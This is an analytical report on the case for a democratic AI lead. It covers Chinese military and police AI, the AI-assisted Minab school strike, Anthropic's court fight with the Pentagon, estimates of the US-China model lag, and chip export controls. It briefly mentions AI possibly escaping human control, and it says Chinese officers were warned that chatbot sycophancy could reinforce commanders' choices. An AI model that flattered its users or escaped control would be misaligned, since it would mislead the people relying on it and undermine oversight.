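Bauschard finds a similar problem in Amodei's own essay. Amodei warns that AI might escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that the same AI will obey whichever government owns it. Amodei could answer that he fears both outcomes and doesn't know which is more likely. That would be consistent, but it would weaken the case for hurrying, because AI provides the military advantage only if governments can control it.

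Amodei's direct reply to people who share Tegmark's fear is that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The value of a lead depends heavily on whether Amodei or Tegmark is right. A two-year lead could be the most valuable thing a democracy has if two years of extra work would probably make AI safe. But if the problem will take 20 years, no proposed lead would be long enough, and only an agreement that also covers China would provide the time.

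Tegmark's reasoning also has a gap, because governments will hold back out of self-interest only if they believe the danger is real, and each would need some assurance that the other believed it too. A government that thought the risk was 5 per cent, or that its rival was secretly continuing, might accept the risk.

### The companies' own interests

The most prominent advocates of this argument run companies that would benefit from it. In 2024, Altman called for "significantly larger quantities" of the infrastructure his company needs. Google announced its support for democratic leadership when it dropped its promise not to build weapons. Anthropic wants the US government to restrain its Chinese competitors.

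Critics disagree about these companies' motives. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has accused Amodei of pursuing a strategy of "regulatory capture". On this view, Anthropic frightens the government into passing rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would drive out start-ups and open-source models.

Karpf has nearly the opposite worry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that those supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. He also observes that Amodei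 is not worried enough to delay the share sale. OpenAI postponed its own share sale until at least 2027, and Altman said the company had too much safety work to do.

In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) lists the statements of support that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis made within hours of Amodei's September essay, and remarks that they seemed almost coordinated. He thinks their competitive, financial and political interests also shaped what they said, though he doesn't accuse them of lying. Other companies' principles also fit their products. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has released open-weight models, argued in July that giving everyone powerful AI would protect people from a future run by a few companies and governments.

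Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, and the mandatory testing it supports would impose costs on Anthropic too. Outsiders can check whether a lead brings military power, or whether Chinese models have weaker safeguards, without trusting anyone at Anthropic. But they have little evidence, besides a company's own promises, of how it would use its time if it were further ahead, and Karpf is right that a promise is worth more when somebody can enforce it.

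## Military and police use of AI by authoritarian and democratic states

Governments have used AI in war and policing for long enough that their record is evidence on whether AI is more dangerous in authoritarian hands, a premise of the argument that democracies should lead in AI. China is the main authoritarian case. The United States is the main democratic case because in 2026 it used AI-assisted targeting in a war while in a court dispute with one of its AI suppliers.

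### "Intelligentised" warfare

Chinese leaders describe three stages in modernising their military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA): mechanisation (better machinery), informatisation (networks and data) and intelligentisation (AI that analyses the data and speeds up decisions) (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, *China's Military AI Wish List*, 2026). PLA doctrine is to try to paralyse an enemy by hitting the points that hold its forces together, such as sensors, communications and command posts. AI is supposed to find those points and pass their locations to a weapon before the enemy can react.

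The PLA also hopes AI will make up for weak officers. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the same three researchers think China's leaders distrust their own chain of command, which has little combat experience. American rules, by contrast, require "appropriate levels of human judgment" from experienced personnel. The researchers fear that the PLA will be tempted to rely on software for the judgment its officers lack, and that it will misread an opponent's signals in a crisis as a result.

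China's official position is that AI will not replace commanders. Its military newspaper has promised this for years, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the army can keep the promise. The South China Morning Post reports that the newspaper has also warned officers about AI sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, which could reinforce a choice a commander has already made. *Artificial Eyes*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, raises a related problem for intelligence officers who rely on models built to conform to Communist Party ideology.

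### Tenders, experiments and systems in use

Most public evidence about Chinese military AI comes from the PLA's requests for bids from companies. These documents show what the PLA wants more clearly than what it already has.

| Evidence | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Request for bids | A training range for hackers that must work with DeepSeek | A unit wanted the system |
| Contract award | 2,857 AI-related awards in 2023 and 2024 | The army hired somebody to supply something |
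| Research paper or patent | Military researchers who trained systems on the outputs of American models | Somebody built or tested a system |
| Statement by users | Aircraft designers who say they use DeepSeek | Use, on the users' word |

Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to make deepfakes, recognise people by their walk, or predict social unrest abroad. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers take this as a sign of wide experimentation and say they can't tell which projects worked. The collection leaves out classified purchases, so it could miss the most advanced programmes and overrepresent ordinary ones.

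Contract awards are firmer evidence, because the army has at least chosen a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an earlier study from the same Georgetown University centre, found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one AI-related contract. Only 338 had won two or more. State-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the army still led among these contractors.

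DeepSeek's models appear often in the newer documents. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of notices requesting tools based on these models. The notices appeared over six months on a site that posts about 25,000 a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), found a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify every tender Cheung had seen.

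*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, gives examples. In August 2025 a unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, and analyse flight paths and images. Other requests were for a command system for a group of unmanned vehicles and for help with "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a training range where DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

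A joint investigation by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, both led by Republicans, describes a notice of 10 July that uses the same two phrases and may concern the same project. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) notes that the committees identified no live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek. The committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the offices of Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

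Anthropic therefore claims more than these documents show when it describes DeepSeek models as "deployed" to coordinate swarms. Anthropic also expects an authoritarian government to field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". The requests suggest a slower process, in which a supplier has three to six months to deliver what may be only a prototype.

There is some evidence that China's military and defence researchers use AI. A senior engineer at the institute that designed two of China's carrier fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. The PLA says AI runs on several of its weapon platforms, including unmanned ones, though the term covers much simpler software than a language model. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in which military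 researchers described training their own systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Chinese specialists disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Supporters at the National University of Defense Technology say it needs less computing power than its rivals and could run close to the battlefield. Cheung and Lau also cite sceptics in the army's own academies, who found the R1 model too large for small drones. The more compact V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Tests were often too small to support firm conclusions. The doubts are mainly about whether the technology works, though some of the writers also want a person to keep control of lethal decisions.

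### Machines in place of enforcers

AI could replace some of the people that repression depends on more easily than others. Suppose a city has 10,000 cameras and one person can watch ten screens. Watching them all day and night takes 3,000 people in three shifts. If software flags 500 clips a day and one person can check 50, ten people are enough. A ruler can select ten people for their loyalty much more easily than 3,000. Arrests still need officers, and a mass protest needs many of them at once, so software replaces far more people in surveillance than in crowd control. (Armed robots could change that.)

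Cheung and Lau report that Chinese police are testing DeepSeek to analyse video of faces, vehicles and crowds, but that most such projects are still pilots. Officers mainly use it to draft documents, and local police forces still depend heavily on manpower. Police use of facial recognition, an older kind of AI, is much more advanced. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where the security services combine it with biometric records and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities.

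The best statistical evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which Martin Beraja, David Yang and two other economists compared 9,267 reported incidents of unrest in China with almost three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after an episode of unrest. Because places with more unrest buy more of the technology, the economists tested whether it worked by looking at weather that makes protests more likely. Such weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition than in places where they had bought less.

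The sellers also produced about 49 per cent more software in the two years after winning a government contract, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Repression and innovation therefore supported each other, contrary to the hope that a controlling government would stifle its own technology industry. The data on unrest come from news reports, so part of the measured fall could reflect censorship of protest coverage, though it is less clear why censorship would vary with the weather.

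Anthropic says in its paper that Chinese exports have helped autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent, but it gives no figures. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest. It found no such pattern in American AI exports or in China's exports of other advanced technology. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. They may have contributed to this decline, or governments that were already becoming more repressive may have sought out the technology.

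Russia and Iran use similar tools. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police arrested him there days later, apparently after identifying him with facial recognition, and Russian courts upheld his fine. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights, but Russia had left the court's system the year before. United Nations investigators reported in 2025 that Iran was using drones, and facial recognition at a university gate, to enforce its compulsory headscarf rule. A state app also increased the number of human enforcers by letting approved volunteers, as well as police, report women who broke the rule.

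This evidence strongly supports the premise as it applies to repression at home. It gives weaker support to the proposed remedy, a democratic lead in AI, because none of these systems needs a frontier model. Probasco and colleagues call China a leader in facial recognition, so even a two-year American lead in language models would leave the cameras in place. Such a lead might prevent the next step, in which software screens everyone's messages and selects people to investigate.

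### Maven and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces chose targets with the help of Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends what to strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. President Trump publicly blamed Iran. Within weeks, Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, quoted a Ukrainian drone developer on the dangers of semi-autonomous warfare. Bloomberg later published fuller accounts after speaking to officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review.

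*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from an openly partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's findings in less dramatic terms than its title. Investigators found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, too much reliance on AI and staff cuts in the office responsible for protecting civilians had all contributed to the strike. According to an earlier Bloomberg report, relayed in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Шафирко, 2026) on a Russian state news site, an analyst noticed years before the war that the former military site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database from which the United States chose its targets, so the note never reached commanders.

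Others reject or limit the blame placed on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes AI helped with targeting but a person made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human always decides, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

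All of these statements could be true. If the database listed the school as a military site, software that worked perfectly would still recommend striking it, and Bloomberg says Maven did recommend it. A person who then approved the strike quickly, using the same database, would add almost no protection. Human approval therefore doesn't settle whether AI contributed.

Faster targeting leads to more mistakes per day even if AI makes no more mistakes per target than people do. Suppose that one target entry in 200 is out of date. Planners who strike 100 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every two days, and may discover the first mistake before making the third. Planners who strike 1,000 a day will hit about five wrong ones on the first day. Commanders could use the time AI saves to check each target more carefully, but at the start of a war they have strong reasons to strike more targets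 instead.

The Pentagon has been slow to account for the Iran school strike. It began an investigation in March and interviewed service members. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were demanding the results. CNN found that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published any findings.

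### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US military was using Claude in Iran while trying to get rid of it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the most detailed account, drawing on the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon (now officially the Department of War), ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war began.

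On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a product from its own systems and its contractors' military work. Officials then had up to 180 days to remove Claude. Besides the refusal, they gave as reasons that Anthropic could change the model's safeguards and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked that conversation to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

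The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that an elected government answers to voters for how it fights, while a software company does not. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they use it. Amodei himself ranks AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments. But "any lawful use" restrains the military only as far as the law does, and Amodei has asked for new laws because he thinks current laws let the government buy and analyse personal data in bulk.

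Anthropic challenged its label as a supply chain risk under two laws, with opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly.

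The majority read that law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, writing that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using an old one forever. They accepted that the company's campaigning on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term.

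Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deceit, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that, on the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, but the exclusion remains in force for now. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

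### What democratic checks restrained

In these two American cases, the checks exposed a good deal but prevented little. The press revealed how the Minab strike probably happened, but only months after the children had died. Members of Congress asked for the findings but did not get them. The courts ruled on whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, but not on whether it could use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

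Anthropic lost military business because of its refusal, but its two bans would not have covered Minab, where a person apparently approved the target. One company's terms also cannot keep a technology from a government that has other suppliers. Segal concludes that whether companies or the state should govern AI remains an open question.

A critic can reasonably say that the argument for a democratic lead relies on restraints that fail when they matter most. Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?*, written before the war, argued that testing, public debate and legal review are slow by design, so a government that treats AI as a race will feel pressure to cut them. The article's claim that armies had barely used AI for fighting is now out of date. But the loss of staff who protected civilians, just before a war fought at Maven's speed, is close to what it warned about.

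Defenders of the premise can answer that China has no counterpart to any of this. No Chinese company is known to have publicly refused the army's terms and then beaten it in court, as Anthropic did in California. The Chinese army may not need a developer's consent, since anyone can run an open-weight model. Chinese newspapers don't publish leaks from military investigations, and the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. This secrecy also distorts the comparison. The worst known error involving AI targeting is American partly because the American public learned of it, and partly because the United States has been fighting, while China has not fought a major war since 1979.

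The second reading is stronger on domestic repression, since Chinese police already use AI against protest, while Americans can still sue, publish and vote. It is mostly untested in war. Publicity after a disaster can make another less likely only if it forces the government to change something, and nobody outside the Pentagon yet knows whether the government has made any such change.

The rehearing could matter more than the original dispute. If the full court adopts Henderson's view, the government could not label AI companies a security risk under the 2018 law for openly refusing certain uses, though it could still buy from other suppliers. If the majority's view survives, a supplier that limits military use could lose the Pentagon's contractors as customers, as well as the Pentagon itself.

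## The size of the American lead and the control of chips

Amodei's plan to slow down without losing the lead works only if American developers know how far ahead they are. Estimates published in 2026 range from about six weeks to eleven months, partly because analysts measure different things.

### How analysts measure a lead

Most estimates of the American lead are in months. An analyst takes the best Chinese model, finds the first American model that did as well on the same tests, and counts the time between the two. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model, which has to be forecast. The two gaps are equal only if both countries improve at the same speed.

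Other analysts measure the lead by counting chips. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, put American compute at roughly seven times China's in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026. Segal's figures for May 2025 imply a ratio of five. Anthropic cites a study's estimate that the ratio will be about 11 if the United States tightens its controls. These ratios are for different years and may not cover the same chips. If Alibaba rents chips in Malaysia, analysts who count by location would attribute them to Malaysia, even though the user is Chinese.

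Money is a third measure of the American lead. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Wang also says that American developers can earn far more revenue.

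A financial lead may take a year or more to appear in test scores, because the money must first be spent on chips and the chips used to train models. Compute also determines how widely a country can use its models. With seven times the chips, a country could run seven times as many copies of an equally good model, but test scores would not measure that advantage.

### Turning test scores into months

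In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, in which models are the students and test tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the method assumes that

chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

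CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then plots ability against release date to see when American models passed the Chinese model's level. Each additional 400 points on its scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50 per cent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance.

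On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only about two months behind. Developers can pick tests that suit their models, and public test questions can leak into training data. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants America to be ahead, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results and included two that were not public. On one of those two, which involves rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Both scored above 95 per cent in mathematics contests, which no longer separate the best models.

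Percentages can mislead for a related reason, which is that they mean little on a scale with no natural zero. Caixin reports that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 per cent apart in the Stanford index, and describes this as near parity. By scaling01's preliminary estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 155.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scores 160 on another index, made by the research group Epoch AI. This gap is also under 3 per cent, but it puts Kimi K3 about five months behind.

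### Estimates from 2026

Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, was the strongest evidence that China had caught up with America. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). On Artificial Analysis' index, scaling01 found a gap of about six weeks. More than half of that index is agent tasks and short programming problems, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. On Epoch AI's index, which gives more weight to difficult tests, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

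Kimi K3 did worse at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model had to exploit a known flaw in a web browser's software. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3 completed the institutes' simulated attack on a weakly defended network in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, had succeeded in three of ten attempts three months earlier. The lag was therefore three months when measured by first success, but longer when measured by when models became reliable.

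| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests | 8 |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on its developer's tests | 2 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, computer security | 4 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index | 1.5 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
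| Epoch AI | Average from 2023 to late 2025 (range 4 to 14) | 7 |
| Wang, November 2026 | His overall judgement | 6 to 9 |

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed ones, or 8 points on its index. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same four-month gap, citing Mozilla. But Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months rather than four. Both estimates can be right if progress sped up in 2026.

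All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, selected partners got it on 7 April, and the public got the similarly capable Fable 5 in June. Counting from the February date instead of the June one would add three and a half months to the American lead. The earlier date matters more to a government that can use its companies' unreleased models, and the later one to everybody else. Chinese developers may hold models back too, though scaling01 thinks American companies were doing so because they were unsure how the law would treat models with dangerous abilities.

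The lag also grows between releases. If Kimi K3 was five months behind in July and no Chinese model had passed it by mid-November, China was nine months behind by then, without Chinese developers having slowed down. Wang's figure of six to nine months is therefore consistent with the July estimates. Scaling01's forecast is less favourable to China: Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, eleven months after its release.

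### What a lag of six, nine or twelve months means

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. At that doubling rate, each 3.6 months of lag halves the length of tasks a follower's models can complete relative to the leader's.

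| Lag | Doublings | How many times shorter the follower's tasks are | Follower's task length if the leader manages 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 5.7 | 4.8 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10.1 | 2.7 hours |

With a nine-month lag, the American model could do more than three working days of a programmer's work, and the Chinese model a little over half a day's.

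The calculation assumes that Chinese models follow the same curve as American ones, only later. It also assumes that a lag measured on a broad index applies to METR's tasks, which are mostly about software. Neither assumption is certain, given the difference between Kimi K3's performance in web design and in hacking. The result also depends on the doubling time. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every eight months, a nine-month lag would mean that the leader's tasks were only 2.2 times as long as the follower's.

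If the lag in months stays constant, so does the ratio between the lengths of task the leader and follower can manage, but the difference in hours keeps growing. After another year on the same trend, the leader would manage tasks of about 270 hours and a follower nine months behind would manage tasks of about 48. Whether that difference matters depends on the job. Facial recognition doesn't need a frontier model, but an agent that runs a long hacking campaign may.

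### Why governments control chips

AI developers need researchers, data, electricity and chips, and China has the first three. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and that it produces far more science and engineering graduates. Chhabra, who runs Anthropic's national security work, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant factor that the United States can control.

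A handful of companies in a few allied countries make those chips. Nvidia and AMD design them in the United States, and Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan and has begun to make some in America. TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

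China can't legally buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Its chipmakers can use older machines that print with deep ultraviolet light, but to get fine detail they have to expose the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. Anthropic says China also can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Even if its chipmakers solve the printing problem, they will still be short of memory.

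Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period. If Nvidia tripled its output, Huawei's would rise by half even as it fell from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's.

Such figures are rough. Chhabra said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers produced probably a hundred times as many. That would put Chinese output at 0.25 per cent of American output, a sixteenth of the later estimate for Huawei alone. The estimates cover different years and companies, but that hardly explains so wide a gap. By both estimates, China makes only a small fraction of what American companies sell. Wang thinks Chinese chips have improved tremendously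 but will still need at least another decade to come close to competing with the leading American ones.

### The controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just under the limits. The department lowered the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed slower chips again. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. Industry and allied governments objected, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

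President Trump then loosened the limits on China itself. In December 2025, he said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. He did not extend this to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Six days earlier, Chhabra had urged senators to resist H200 sales.

The most recent rule goes the other way. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says its purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main provisions:

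- An exporter needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count too.
- Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.
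- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license, because the department fears that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned companies are exempt but exporters must report the sales.
- Factories that make chips for designers with Chinese parent companies have fewer ways to show that the chips are not for AI data centres.

The rule also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights.

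The limit on rented computing is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. Given Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, 750 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need about five months to repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking, a leading Chinese model of November 2025, and about seven years to repeat that of GPT-5. The limit therefore stops anyone from training a frontier model in one place but still allows serious work on smaller models.

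A Chinese company could still rent a permitted amount at each of several separate data centres. But if the operator links the centres to work as one, the rule adds their capacity together. Separate centres are of little use for one large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but they would be adequate for small experiments or for serving customers.

### Ways round the controls

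Chinese developers have obtained American chips in at least four ways, and not all of them were illegal.

Some Chinese companies bought chips before American export controls barred their sale. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had acquired about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the first controls, and DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the slower chips that Nvidia was legally selling to China in 2023. Stockpiles lose value as newer chips arrive, so buying early helps for a few years at most.

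Some advanced chips reach China through smuggling. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If we assume that each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the servers would contain about 62,500 chips. The $2.5 billion figure is an allegation, and nobody knows what share of all smuggling the case represents.

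Renting abroad was probably Chinese companies' most important route to restricted chips for their best models. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. Cornelißen cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. In May Anthropic described a gap in the law, which covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The November rule suggests that some past arrangements had already broken the law, a reading that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

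The fourth route is licensed sales, but Wang writes that the Chinese government restricts purchases of Nvidia chips because it wants developers to buy Chinese ones. So even if the United States licensed more sales, Chinese developers wouldn't necessarily get more chips.

### Whether the controls slow China down

Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese companies. Anthropic reports that executives at leading developers say a shortage of compute is a main constraint and blame export controls for it. An executive at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". Executives who want more chips have a motive to complain, but admitting that they may fall further behind could also worry their investors.

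The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports forecasts from unnamed people familiar with Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Cornelißen estimates that Kimi K4 might then not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

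Longer intervals between releases would increase China's lag, but would not double it. Suppose that each Moonshot model is five months behind on the day it comes out. With a release every six months, the lag grows from five months to 11 before the next model comes out, and averages eight. With a release every 12 months, it grows to 17 and averages 11. Other Chinese developers might shorten the lag by releasing models in between, unless the same rule had slowed them too.

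These predictions date from when the rule was a week old. GLM-5.5 was late before the rule took effect, and one source blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation. Z.ai also found a partial workaround in GLM-5.4, which it released on 23 November. The model has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models with two or three trillion.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Wang estimates a lag of six to nine months for late 2026, so four years of controls haven't clearly widened the gap. A critic can take this as proof that the controls have failed. Chhabra responds by asking where the United States would be without them. China matched the American pace with a fraction of the compute, and it might have caught up with free access to chips, though no one can observe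 what would have happened. There is good evidence that the controls make chips scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but much weaker evidence that they have lengthened the American lead.

### Nvidia's case

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure at a trade show in Taipei in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. He argues that China will build AI whatever Washington does, so what matters is whose hardware it uses. Programmers who learn Nvidia's software tend to stay with Nvidia's chips. If the controls push Chinese programmers to Huawei, Huawei gets their money and their help in improving its products, which it can later sell around the world. American companies then lose sales, and the United States loses influence over the technology other countries use.

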